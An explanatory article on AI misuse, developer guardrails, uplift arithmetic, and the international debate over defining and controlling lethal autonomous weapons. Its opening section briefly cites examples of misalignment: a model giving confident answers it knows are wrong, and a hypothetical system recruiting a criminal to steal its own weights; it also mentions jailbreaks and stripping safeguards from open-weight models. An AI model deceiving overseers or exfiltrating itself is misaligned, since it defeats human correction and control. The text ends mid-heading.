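# Autonomous weapons, social manipulation and other misuses of AI, and the guardrails meant to prevent them

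## What misuse and guardrails mean

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person, a group or a state to cause harm. A hacker who has a chatbot write malicious code misuses AI, and so does a government that uses face recognition to persecute a minority. The systems range from narrow software that steers a drone or matches faces to general-purpose models that answer questions, write programs and carry out long tasks by themselves, such as those made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

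A guardrail is any measure by an AI developer or provider that stops, limits or detects harmful use of a model. Guardrails do not cover everyone, because armies and police forces can build or buy their own systems. Limits on those systems have to come from law, contracts and perhaps one day a treaty on autonomous weapons that states have discussed for years.

### Intent, and the harms that lack it

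*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, sorts severe harms largely by who, if anyone, had bad intent. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches skilled people at most mental work.) Its example of misuse is a hacker who gets an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure. Its example of an accident is an AI agent running a power grid that overloads a line, without information that the line needs maintenance, and causes a blackout. In misalignment, the system itself works against its developer's intent, for instance by giving confident answers that human checkers accept although the system in some sense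 knows they are wrong. The paper uses "know" very broadly, to include biases a model picked up in training.

Some harm comes from neither misuse nor malfunction. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) calls such risks structural. A risk is structural if it would stay about the same even if any one person had behaved better. The paper's example is the European railways of 1914. On one reading of how the First World War began, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn mostly defensive decisions into a general war, even though the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. An arms race in autonomous weapons may well be structural too. The paper quotes the former US defence official Bob Work, who thought his country would pursue such weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage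 from it.

Harm from AI can have more than one kind of cause. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, people first suspected its vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because jumpy braking would look bad beside competitors' cars. The crash was an accident, but it also had a structural cause in competitive pressure. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help steal its own parameters, which would be both misalignment and misuse.

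Some definitions of misuse require that the harm go against the developer's wishes. This is reasonable for a company guarding a chatbot, but it fails for a defence ministry that trains its own targeting model. The ministry is both developer and user, so its use of the model doesn't go against the developer's wishes. A definition meant to cover states has to drop this condition.

Fixing misalignment does not prevent misuse, because a system that faithfully does what its user wants will do so for a bad user too. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, but that methods without this side effect are possible in principle.

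### Uplift, dual use and the two levels of guardrail

Uplift is how much more likely or more damaging an attack becomes because the attacker has AI, compared with the tools available without it. It is a better measure of the harm AI adds than the total harm done with AI, because poisoners, hackers and propagandists were already causing harm before language models existed. Researchers estimate it with uplift studies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence guided by experts from more than 30 countries and international bodies, explains that these studies compare people who do a task with an AI model against people who have, for example, only the internet.

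A model's estimated risk depends on what it is compared with. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. Bengio and colleagues also define "marginal risk", which counts only what a model adds to existing models and other technologies. A new model that equals a rival's could therefore bring large uplift and almost no marginal risk. When Google decides whether to release a model, it considers the added risk probably low if other public models are as capable and have few safeguards. That reasoning has some logic, but every developer can apply it to the others, and the total risk is no smaller because each developer's share is small.

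Guardrails are difficult to design because most harmful knowledge is dual use, meaning that it also has legitimate uses. Software that searches for new drugs can also find new toxins. Anderljung and Hazell describe a Misuse-Use Tradeoff, in which a restriction can easily hinder honest users more than attackers. In 2023 they found that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 would not generate a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. They also point out that AI is only one input to an attack. A toxin designed on a computer can't hurt anyone until someone buys the ingredients, makes it and spreads it, which is why export controls on chemical weapons mostly cover the chemicals.

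Many developers have set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one for models that significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential. A higher threshold covers models that could replace a world-leading specialist whom a well-funded weapons team would otherwise have to recruit. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says that the company will not deploy a model rated "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and that a model rated "Critical" needs safeguards while still in development. Suspicion can be enough to start this process. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a new model, after rating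 earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

Guardrails work at two levels. Model-level guardrails depend on what the model has learned. The model either refuses a request or lacks the dangerous knowledge to fulfil it. Deployment-level guardrails are outside the model and include filters, account monitoring, identity checks, access tiers and terms of use. Many filters depend on a classifier, a separate program that labels inputs or outputs as harmful or harmless. Developers use deployment-level guardrails partly because users keep finding jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse.

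Both levels depend on the provider keeping control of the model. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues note that the developer cannot recall such a model, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that users can run it without being monitored. Anderljung and Hazell report that users could turn off the safety filter in early versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, by deleting a few lines of code.

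### The main channels

Researchers listed the dangers of AI misuse before today's chatbots existed. In February 2017, a workshop at Oxford brought together specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. The resulting report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), had 26 authors, including Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of Anthropic. It grouped threats into digital security (automated hacking and phishing), physical security (drones and autonomous weapons) and political security (surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked video). It had no separate category for biological weapons. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to make familiar attacks cheaper, so that more people could mount them against more targets, and to make possible attacks that no human team could steer, such as a swarm of thousands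 of tiny drones.

Eight years later, biological misuse is near the top of every list, and several lists no longer include drones. Bengio and colleagues have chapters on manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons, but none on autonomous weapons or surveillance, because they cover only general-purpose AI and the risks that arise at its frontier. They also document the use of AI for fraud, for example with cloned voices, and for sexual imagery of children or of adults who didn't consent.

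The developers' frameworks are selective too. Google has misuse thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and for cyberattacks, and "exploratory" ones for harmful manipulation. Anthropic's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research; it leaves other concerns to its usage policy (the rules on what customers may do with a model) and its research on social effects. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* put persuasion outside the thresholds, to be dealt with through rules on model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of abuse. But in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) listed harmful manipulation among the risks in its new Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit Californian and EU rules. The companies' frameworks in turn served as a foundation for those laws,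 according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research centre.

Anderljung and Hazell count autonomous weapons and government surveillance as misuse, and cite the persecution of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Seizure of power is the least established as a misuse in this literature. Anthropic comes close to addressing it by setting a threshold for AI that automates the work of top research teams, partly because such AI could rapidly upset the global balance of power. Anthropic recommends that developers who reach this threshold be able to stop even their own chief executive from getting around the rules.

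| Channel | Likely user | What the AI contributes | What mainly governs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Armed forces; possibly armed groups with adapted drones | Navigation, and finding and engaging targets without an operator | Law, above all the law of war; usage policies where a company supplies the model |
| Large-scale manipulation | Governments, political operatives, extremists | Cheap, tailored text, images and conversation | Usage policies; an exploratory threshold at Google |
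| Biological and chemical attacks | Individuals and small teams; at the higher threshold, well-funded groups | Expert knowledge and laboratory guidance | Capability thresholds; law controls the materials |
| Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-linked hackers | Finding software flaws, writing malicious code | Capability thresholds at Google and OpenAI; criminal law |
| Mass surveillance | Governments and their security services | Sorting bulk data, recognising faces and voices | National law; usage policies and contracts |
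| Seizure of power | Rulers, military factions, insiders at an AI company | Work that would otherwise need many willing people | Constitutional law; usage policies |

Thresholds are the main guardrail in the rows where the feared user is an outsider who needs the provider's help, but they hardly apply when the user is a state.

### A worked example

The reason shows up in simple arithmetic. All the numbers that follow are invented.

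Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out an attack. Without help, 1% of them (10 people) succeed. With help from an AI model, 3% (30 people) succeed, so the model's uplift is 20 additional successful attacks.

Now the provider adds a guardrail that denies help to 90% of them. The 900 it turns away fall back on their own abilities, and 1% of 900 is 9. The 100 who get through succeed at the aided rate, and 3% of 100 is 3. The total is 12. In general, for *N* attackers with an unaided success rate *p₀*, an aided rate *p₁* and a share *d* whom the guardrail denies help,

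successes = *N* × [*d* × *p₀* + (1 − *d*) × *p₁*].

So the guardrail removes 18 of the 20 extra attacks, or 90% of the uplift, and leaves the original 10, which no guardrail on the model can prevent. The proportion is the same if we count damage instead of attacks. If each aided attack does twice the damage of an unaided one, AI raises total damage from 10 units to 60, and the guardrail lowers it to 15, cutting the extra damage from 50 units to 5.

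This calculation probably overstates how well the guardrail works, because it treats the 100 people who get through as a random sample. People who defeat a safeguard are likely to be more skilled than average and to succeed more than 3% of the time. Whether 12 is a good result also depends on the attack. It would be for phishing, but even two extra successes would be unacceptable for an engineered pandemic.

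For users who run their own copy of the model, *d* is zero, because no provider reads their requests or closes their accounts, and they can retrain a model that refuses. If all 1,000 attackers have a copy as capable as the guarded model, the total returns to 30, however good the guardrail on the provider's own service. Suppose instead that the 900 attackers the provider turned away download a weaker open-weight model that raises their success rate to 2%. They now succeed 18 times, and the 3 successful attacks by the others bring the total to 21. That restores 9 of the 18 attacks the guardrail had prevented, and none of those 9 required a jailbreak. Someone who steals the weights is in the same position as these users, which is why Google pairs its thresholds with security levels for the weights.

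A government with its own model is an even odder case, because it is a single actor, not one of a thousand, and it may be able to do the harmful thing without AI. Secret police could always follow people. AI changes how many they can follow at once, and a success rate does not measure that.

### A novelist and a government

A novelist who asks a chatbot which poison a jealous chemist might use, and how long the victim would take to die, is not misusing it, because the victim is fictional. But a poisoner can type the same words, and the words alone don't reveal the intent. A reasonable basis for a guardrail is uplift, meaning how much an answer would help someone cause harm. The novelist needs symptoms and a plausible timeline, which many detective stories already supply. A precise dose, a place to buy the poison and a way to evade the toxicology test would help a murderer far more than a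 novelist. A model can give the first kind of detail and withhold the second without knowing who is asking. The other option is to check identity. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its filters, which suits a university toxicologist much better than a novelist working at home. Models will still refuse some honest writers and answer some poisoners who pass as writers.

Suppose a government tracks a religious minority by face recognition and detains people based on the results, all under statutes its own parliament passed. If legality decided what counts as misuse, no state could misuse AI at home as long as it changed the law first. Brundage and colleagues judged harm from the victim's point of view, which avoids that result but is too broad by itself, because a murderer under arrest is also worse off, and so is a soldier whom the enemy lawfully shoots. The standard has to be independent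 of both the state's statutes and the victim's complaint. Human rights law and the law of war are the obvious candidates. Anderljung and Hazell cite a UN report which found that the treatment of the Uyghurs might amount to crimes against humanity, a finding that does not depend on Chinese law.

Reasonable people disagree about a wide range of uses between such cases and ordinary policing. Anderljung and Hazell call misuse an "undeniably contentious and political concept" and keep to examples that large parts of society would recognise as harmful. A company that sells to a government ministry may not be able to avoid the contested uses, because its contract has to permit or forbid them.

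## What counts as an autonomous weapon

States argued for more than a decade about what an autonomous weapon is before they agreed on a working description in September 2026. The description comes from a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. It defines a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) roughly as a combination of weapon and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. It doesn't mention AI, so a radar-hunting missile with decades-old electronics can qualify and a drone with a modern neural network may not. The description isn't binding, and states can still revise it.

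### The wording

The main sentence of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December 2025, changed in four places in the final version. That version is paragraph 25 of the group's report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3), which the international lawyer Aurel Sari examines in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

| December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|
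| "a functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components | a combination of such components "operating together" |
| "can identify, select, and engage a target" | "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" |
| no mention of death in the main sentence | "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks" | "without intervention by a human being operating the system" |

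The definition includes the word "combination" because an autonomous weapon can consist of several machines. A drone may supply the picture, a computer in a truck may pick the target, and a launcher elsewhere may fire. On Sari's reading, "functionally integrated" limited the weapon to the parts it needs to work. A military weather station that sends wind data to a missile battery would not count, because the battery can fire without it. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that "operating together" means the same thing, but Sari doubts this. In a network where any of several sensors might supply the data for the next strike, nobody can say in advance which machines make up the weapon. An ordinary surveillance drone might then need the legal review that Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires for new weapons.

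On 4 September, hours before the group adopted its report, the chair read several understandings into the record, according to a United Nations transcript. He said the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them. The definition depends on what a system can do, not on its intended purpose or primary function. The group had considered proposals based on those criteria but had not adopted them. So a manufacturer can't take a weapon out of the definition by marketing it as a piloted drone with a backup mode. Under this test, a software update could also quickly turn a large fleet of piloted drones into autonomous weapons.

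Identifying a target means recognising an object as, say, a tank. Selecting it means choosing that tank to attack, and engaging it means using force. The group dropped "identify" in May 2025 and restored it that December. Sari thinks the list of verbs is a mistake. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), he points out that people and machines share in identifying and selecting targets. Long before launch, for example, someone has decided that hostile radars are fair targets, stored their signatures and set how close a match must be. If that much human involvement excluded a weapon, the definition would cover hardly any weapons.

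Under paragraph 25a, a weapon still counts as autonomous if people have set only a category of targets or its characteristics, but not if they have chosen a specific target or a "specific group of targets". Delegates argued over the order of those words on 31 August, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Bangladesh wanted "a group of specific targets" because it feared that "a specific group" might let a machine pick individual victims from a broad class. The chair kept his order and recorded that the phrase means a grouping that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. For example, six tanks that they have identified on a ridge are a specific group, but "any tank in the valley" is a category, so a weapon that chooses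 among the tanks there is autonomous.

States also disagreed about whether to mention death. South Korea proposed adding "lethal force" or "causing death to a person" to the main sentence. Panama objected that the law of war has no category of "lethal" weapons and protects people from injury as well as death, and civilian property from damage. The final sentence mentions loss of life, but the chair reads "capable of" as applying to those words too, so a weapon that could kill counts as autonomous even when its user sends it against an empty warehouse.

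### The Red Cross and Pentagon definitions

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the law of war, gave a shorter definition in its 2021 position, describing autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. After someone activates the weapon, a match between its sensor data and a general "target profile" triggers the strike. The user doesn't choose the specific target and may not know exactly when or where the weapon will hit it. This definition doesn't require the weapon to be lethal or to identify targets as a separate step. Even so, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft paragraph 25 "workable and principled" and urged states not to narrow it.

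The US Defense Department uses its own definitions, set out in Directive 3000.09, which was last updated in 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the directive classifies weapons by the human operator's role rather than by how advanced the technology is. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. With a human-supervised weapon, an operator can watch and halt the engagement. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. This category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which steer themselves to the selected target. The directive covers both lethal and non-lethal force, as the text annotated by CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, shows, but it excludes mines and cyber capabilities.

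All three definitions cover the core case, a machine that selects whom to attack. They differ on whether to include supervised weapons, mines and weapons that only injure.

### Borderline cases

The ICRC has described mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons because the victim's presence sets them off, but the Pentagon excludes them. Paragraph 25 could go either way on a landmine that explodes under any heavy vehicle, whether a tank or a school bus, depending on whether a pressure plate can be said to "identify" anything. The question has limited practical importance because other rules already govern landmines. Some naval mines are a clearer case. The American CAPTOR mine of the Cold War listened for submarines and released a homing torpedo when it detected a hostile one. It fits paragraph 25 well, though the US directive still exempts it as a mine.

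A ship's close-in defence gun, such as the American Phalanx, has seconds to stop an incoming missile. In automatic mode it detects, tracks and fires by itself while the crew watches and can stop it. By 2015 at least 30 countries had defensive systems with a supervised autonomous mode. CNAS (2021) notes that the US military has deployed weapons that automate every step from detection to attack. The Pentagon would call the Phalanx human-supervised. Under the experts' text it is probably a LAWS, because it can fire without anyone pressing a button and could kill the crew of an aircraft. Being a LAWS does not make a weapon unlawful, though, and few people object to these guns.

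Loitering munitions are drones that circle over an area and then dive onto a target. Many have a pilot who watches the video and chooses what to hit, and those fall outside the definition unless they can also choose targets without the pilot. Israel's Harpy needs no pilot, and its user can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. It searches for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, dives on a match and breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. The Harpy is autonomous under the chair's reading because it finds the individual radar itself, even though people chose the category of target.

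Suppose a pilot locks a drone onto a particular armoured vehicle. Jamming cuts the radio link 500 metres from the target, and the drone's camera and software guide it the rest of the way. Because a person chose the vehicle, the strike is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition and falls within the exclusion in paragraph 25a. If the vehicle disappears behind a barn and the drone attacks a similar-looking one instead, the software has selected the target. The difference between the two cases may be a few lines of code that no outside observer can see. Because the test is capability, a drone that could switch targets this way is arguably a LAWS even when it doesn't.

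Ireland warned that an operator's assessment of a target gets worse the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels. For example, an operator might choose to attack a convoy of soldiers at noon, but by six the convoy might be carrying refugees instead. Brazil wanted to tie the exclusion to the moment and circumstances of the attack, and several states supported it. The chair's recorded understanding settles who must choose the group but not how long that choice stays valid.

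Finally, suppose that software studies phone records and drone footage and proposes a target, an officer approves it after ten seconds, and a pilot drops an ordinary bomb. Militaries call such software a decision-support system. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, concluded that the group's draft description would not cover it, because a human still intervenes between the proposal and the strike. The final text sets no minimum for what that human has to do, so an approval given without thought still counts as an intervention. Under Sari's broad reading of "operating together", the definition might cover the software when it feeds an autonomous weapon, but not when a person approves every strike. This is the definition's largest gap, because an army could automate nearly all of its targeting without using anything the definition covers.

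### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Whether or not a system counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS), its use in war has to comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how wars are fought. Most of the debate is about three of its rules.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives, not civilians. It also protects fighters who surrender or are too badly wounded to keep fighting. A drone that recognises armed men might find a soldier who was a lawful target until a second ago, when he dropped his rifle and raised his hands. The ICRC finds it hard to picture a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking these rules.

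Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Suppose a radar-hunting munition finds a hostile radar on the roof of a block of flats. The radar is a lawful target, but whether attacking it is proportionate depends on how many people are at home and how much the radar matters to the battle that day. A sensor that detects radar emissions cannot measure either. Sari reports wide agreement that current systems cannot make such judgements.

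Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians, such as checking the target and choosing the least harmful suitable weapon. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to its normal route. The bus may have been a military objective in the morning, but a strike in the afternoon would kill commuters, so a person or machine has to check again. For this reason, the ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

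The duty to check is hard to apply to a weapon that finds its own targets. Sari divides it into four tasks: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding whether the intended target is legally a military objective, and confirming that the particular object detected is that target. People can decide before launch that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, but they can't confirm that an object the sensor has yet to detect is a rocket launcher rather than a civilian vehicle. Sari therefore argues that the operator cannot complete the check before launch, and the machine has to do part of it.

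The ICRC takes the opposite view, treating activation as the start of the attack. It requires the user to be satisfied at that moment that every possible strike in the whole area and period will be lawful, which is realistic only with strict limits on targets, place and time. Sari objects that at activation there is no particular object to assess yet. He adds that if people had to make every legal determination beforehand, no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful, which the ICRC itself doesn't claim. One of his solutions is a weapon that breaks off whenever a strike would raise a question it cannot handle, including any expected damage to civilian property.

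The two views may differ less in practice than in theory. Under either, the weapon could fire on the open sea if only warships were nearby. In a city, a user following the ICRC's view could rarely be sure enough to launch the weapon, while under Sari's view the weapon would keep breaking off its attacks.

Not all states accept the same version of these rules. Additional Protocol I sets out the duty to verify, but Türkiye has not joined it. Türkiye stated for the record that the obligations in the experts' text bind each state only to the extent of its existing commitments.

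### What is documented from the battlefield

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) refers to growing reports that armies are already deploying autonomous weapons. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an agency report in The Express Tribune, states as fact that countries are using them. Countries have used autonomous defensive guns and radar-hunting weapons for decades. There is much less public evidence of drones that choose people or vehicles to attack, partly because wreckage and video of a strike don't show whether a person confirmed the target.

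Libya is the most cited case and possibly the first use of an autonomous weapon, though this has not been established. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that Tripoli government forces had used drones and autonomous weapons, including the Turkish Kargu-2, against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel described these weapons as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. It did not state that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or that the drones had been in autonomous mode when they struck, but news outlets took the report as the first time a robot had hunted people by itself. The manufacturer, STM, has maintained that an operator must confirm each attack.

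In Ukraine, the best-documented form of autonomy is the drone that finishes its attack after jamming cuts the link to its operator. Kateryna Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, estimated that such guidance raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to around 70–80%. This gives militaries a strong incentive to use it, and it doesn't require the drone to choose a target. The Ukrainian company Saker went further, telling *New Scientist* in 2023 that its Scout drone, which can recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment, had carried out attacks on its own on a small scale. Those attacks would count as autonomous engagement under any of the definitions above, but the evidence for them is the manufacturer's own claim.

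The dispute in Gaza is about decision support. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* published six Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of a system called Lavender, which scored residents on how likely they were to belong to an armed group and at one point marked as many as 37,000 people. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mostly to check that the target was male, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. At that rate, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about five working weeks, and about 3,700 of them would be mistakes. The Israeli military denies that it uses AI to identify militants. It describes the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and says that analysts examine each target independently.

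Even if the officers' account is entirely accurate, Lavender was not a LAWS, because people approved the names and aircrews dropped the bombs. The legal question is whether a 20-second check amounts to doing everything feasible to verify a target. If the officers' account is right, it is hard to see how it could.

Published accounts of the 2026 US strikes on Iran also mainly concern AI-assisted targeting. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the American command for the Middle East uses Anthropic's model Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battle scenarios. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads the command, confirmed that his forces used AI tools to sift through data and said that humans make the final decisions on what to shoot. How closely they checked the software's output is not public. None of these accounts describes a weapon that chose its own target.

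### Where language models come in

Militaries use systems such as Claude and ChatGPT mostly for desk work. These systems can summarise intelligence reports, translate intercepted messages, compare plans of attack and write software. A model that reads thousands of reports and suggests which building to bomb is a decision-support system, and the concerns about Lavender apply to it. It can also give fluent reasons for a bad suggestion, which may make a hurried officer less likely to question the suggestion.

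Most guidance on board a weapon works differently from a large language model. The Harpy compares radio signals with a library of known ones. The Israeli SPICE-250 glide bomb compares its camera image with target types it learned before the strike. A small attack drone typically runs a compact image-recognition program that finds a vehicle in the picture and keeps it centred. These programs have to react within a fraction of a second on a cheap, light chip. The largest language models run in data centres, which a drone can't reach when its signal is jammed. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), explains that AI can also just point out objects to a human operator without being able to act on them.

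A provider can therefore forbid an army to use its model to choose targets, as some have tried to do, but it cannot control a seeker that the arms manufacturer built itself. Using a model to write weapon code falls between these two cases. An engineer can ask a language model for help with an attack drone's tracking program, but the finished drone will contain no language model and have no connection to the model's provider.

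## Human control of weapons and the case for and against a ban

In a September 2026 report, states agreed to describe a lethal autonomous weapon as one that picks and attacks its target without an operator intervening. They also agreed that people must keep some control over such weapons. For both to hold, control must mean something other than approving each shot, and governments and campaigners have argued for about ten years over what else it could mean.

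### Four phrases for human control

Campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", which no treaty defines. *Statement on Box V* (2026), by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, argues that without such control, nobody can bear meaningful responsibility for what a weapon does. It also argues that users lack such control unless they have a "functional understanding" of the weapon, which presumably means knowing what it will react to and how it fails, rather than being able to read its code.

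The United States has consistently opposed the phrase "meaningful human control". Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that the phrase implies more supervision than people have over many guided missiles already in service, let alone unguided shells. Horowitz is a political scientist whose office at the Pentagon rewrote the American policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2023.

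The directive requires instead that a weapon's design leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to a 2018 government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, "appropriate" is flexible and can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. Judgment here means deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not steering it. The directive also doesn't require a "human in the loop", a person who approves each attack, and Horowitz writes that his office left those words out on purpose. His example is a missile that a pilot fires into an area without radio contact. The missile searches for a target with its own image recognition, and nobody can call it back. He thinks this meets the standard because a commander authorised the use of force and a pilot launched the missile.

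Such a flexible standard excludes very little by itself. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the rewrite for keeping the ambiguities of the 2012 version. The directive restricts weapons mainly through its review procedure. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming objects are exempt from this review. The deputy secretary can also waive it in cases of "urgent military need", though Congress now requires the Pentagon to report every waiver.

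The 2023 text may soon be replaced. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. In August the Pentagon, also officially called the Department of War, still listed the January 2023 version in its *DoW Issuances*. It is unclear whether it met the 3 September deadline. Whatever the update says, Congress may write the core phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", into law. A Senate committee included it in its draft of the 2027 defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

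The Geneva experts' draft of December 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the use and effects of the weapons comply with international law. Their final report changed this to "control and human judgement". Israel's delegation explained, according to a United Nations transcript, that the old order made it easy to read the phrase as ongoing human control over the weapon. In the new order, "human" describes only "judgement", and control can lie in the weapon's design, its settings or the mission plan. Britain supported the change because it regards control by people as only one part of a wider set of controls. Portugal had objected that control must be inherently human.

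Türkiye then said, according to a second United Nations transcript, that the phrase creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control. The Red Cross (ICRC) delegate agreed that the law of war does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but said it does require people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a particular attack.

### Fifty drones for an hour

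Suppose a commander sends 50 drones into a valley of 20 square kilometres from two to three o'clock to destroy enemy tanks. Scouts have counted 12. Each drone recognises tanks by itself and can strike once. (All numbers in this example are invented.)

| Standard | Before launch | During the hour |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Understand what the drones recognise and how they fail; set tight limits | On a strict reading, watch the drones and be able to stop an attack |
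| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Judge whether the expected effects are lawful; limit targets, area, time and number of strikes | Drones must not significantly change their own mission; someone can switch them off, or they disable themselves |
| Control and human judgement | Make the same legal judgement; control may be indirect | No constant supervision, on the Israeli and Turkish readings |
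| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Use a tested weapon, with care and within the law | Drones stay within the intended time and area, or else break off or ask for instructions |

All four standards impose much the same duties before launch. They differ at 2.25, when a line of tractors carrying refugees enters the valley. Under any of them, a commander who learns of the refugees must call off any attacks that would now be unlawful. But only the strict reading of meaningful human control requires the commander to have someone watching who would notice the refugees. Under the others, it may be enough that the commander judged at two o'clock that refugees were unlikely to come that way.

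Some delegations tried to close this gap. One proposal would have required people to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation". Singapore replied that this amounts to constant control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy, and that nobody could comply in air defence, where missiles arrive within seconds. That objection is good for a ship under attack but poor for drones that circle over a valley for an hour.

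### The limits that make control practical

If nobody supervises the drones, human control depends mostly on limits set beforehand. The GGE on LAWS listed these in the December draft as limits on the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements.

Area and time matter because they determine how many objects the drones see. Suppose six civilian vehicles cross the valley in an hour and the software mistakes one in 50 of them for a tank. The expected number of wrong matches is 6 ÷ 50, or 0.12. If the commander uses the same software to search ten times the area for ten hours, with traffic just as dense, the drones see 600 civilian vehicles and the expected number of wrong matches rises to 12.

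A limit on the number of engagements matters most towards the end of the attack. Once the drones have destroyed all 12 tanks, up to 38 of them are still searching, and unless more tanks arrive, anything else they match will be either a misidentified object or a tank that has already been destroyed. A cap of, say, 15 strikes would prevent most of these errors. Yet the draft that delegates discussed in the final week no longer mentioned the number of engagements. Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC asked for the reference to be restored, while the opposing view was that it duplicated the limit on scale. A cap is also hard to apply under jamming, because the drones can't keep a common count, so the commander would have to launch fewer of them.

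The December draft would also require that a weapon not significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". A drone that learns in flight that trucks often accompany tanks, and starts attacking trucks, would violate this, but a drone that only chooses a new route around a hill would not. Türkiye recorded its understanding that weapons may still perform autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters a person has authorised. Self-protection could be a wide exception if it covers returning fire.

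The draft also required that someone be able to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon be able to destroy or disable itself. Only the second option works under jamming, because a jammed drone can't receive an order to stop, but a timer can still disarm it at a set time.

Finally, operators need to understand what the machine is doing. If they wrongly believe the drones are waiting for approval, they have no control over them. The Department of Defense requires a display that trained operators can readily understand, that clearly distinguishes their actions from the system's, and that reports the system's status.

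None of these measures sets a numerical limit, so a state could restrict its drones to a thousand square kilometres and a week and still comply. The ICRC pointed out that the draft set no maximum area or time, and argued that weakening it further would therefore make it meaningless. Bangladesh feared that phrases such as "can limit" make the safeguards optional. Canada does not regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations.

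### Why an approval may not be control

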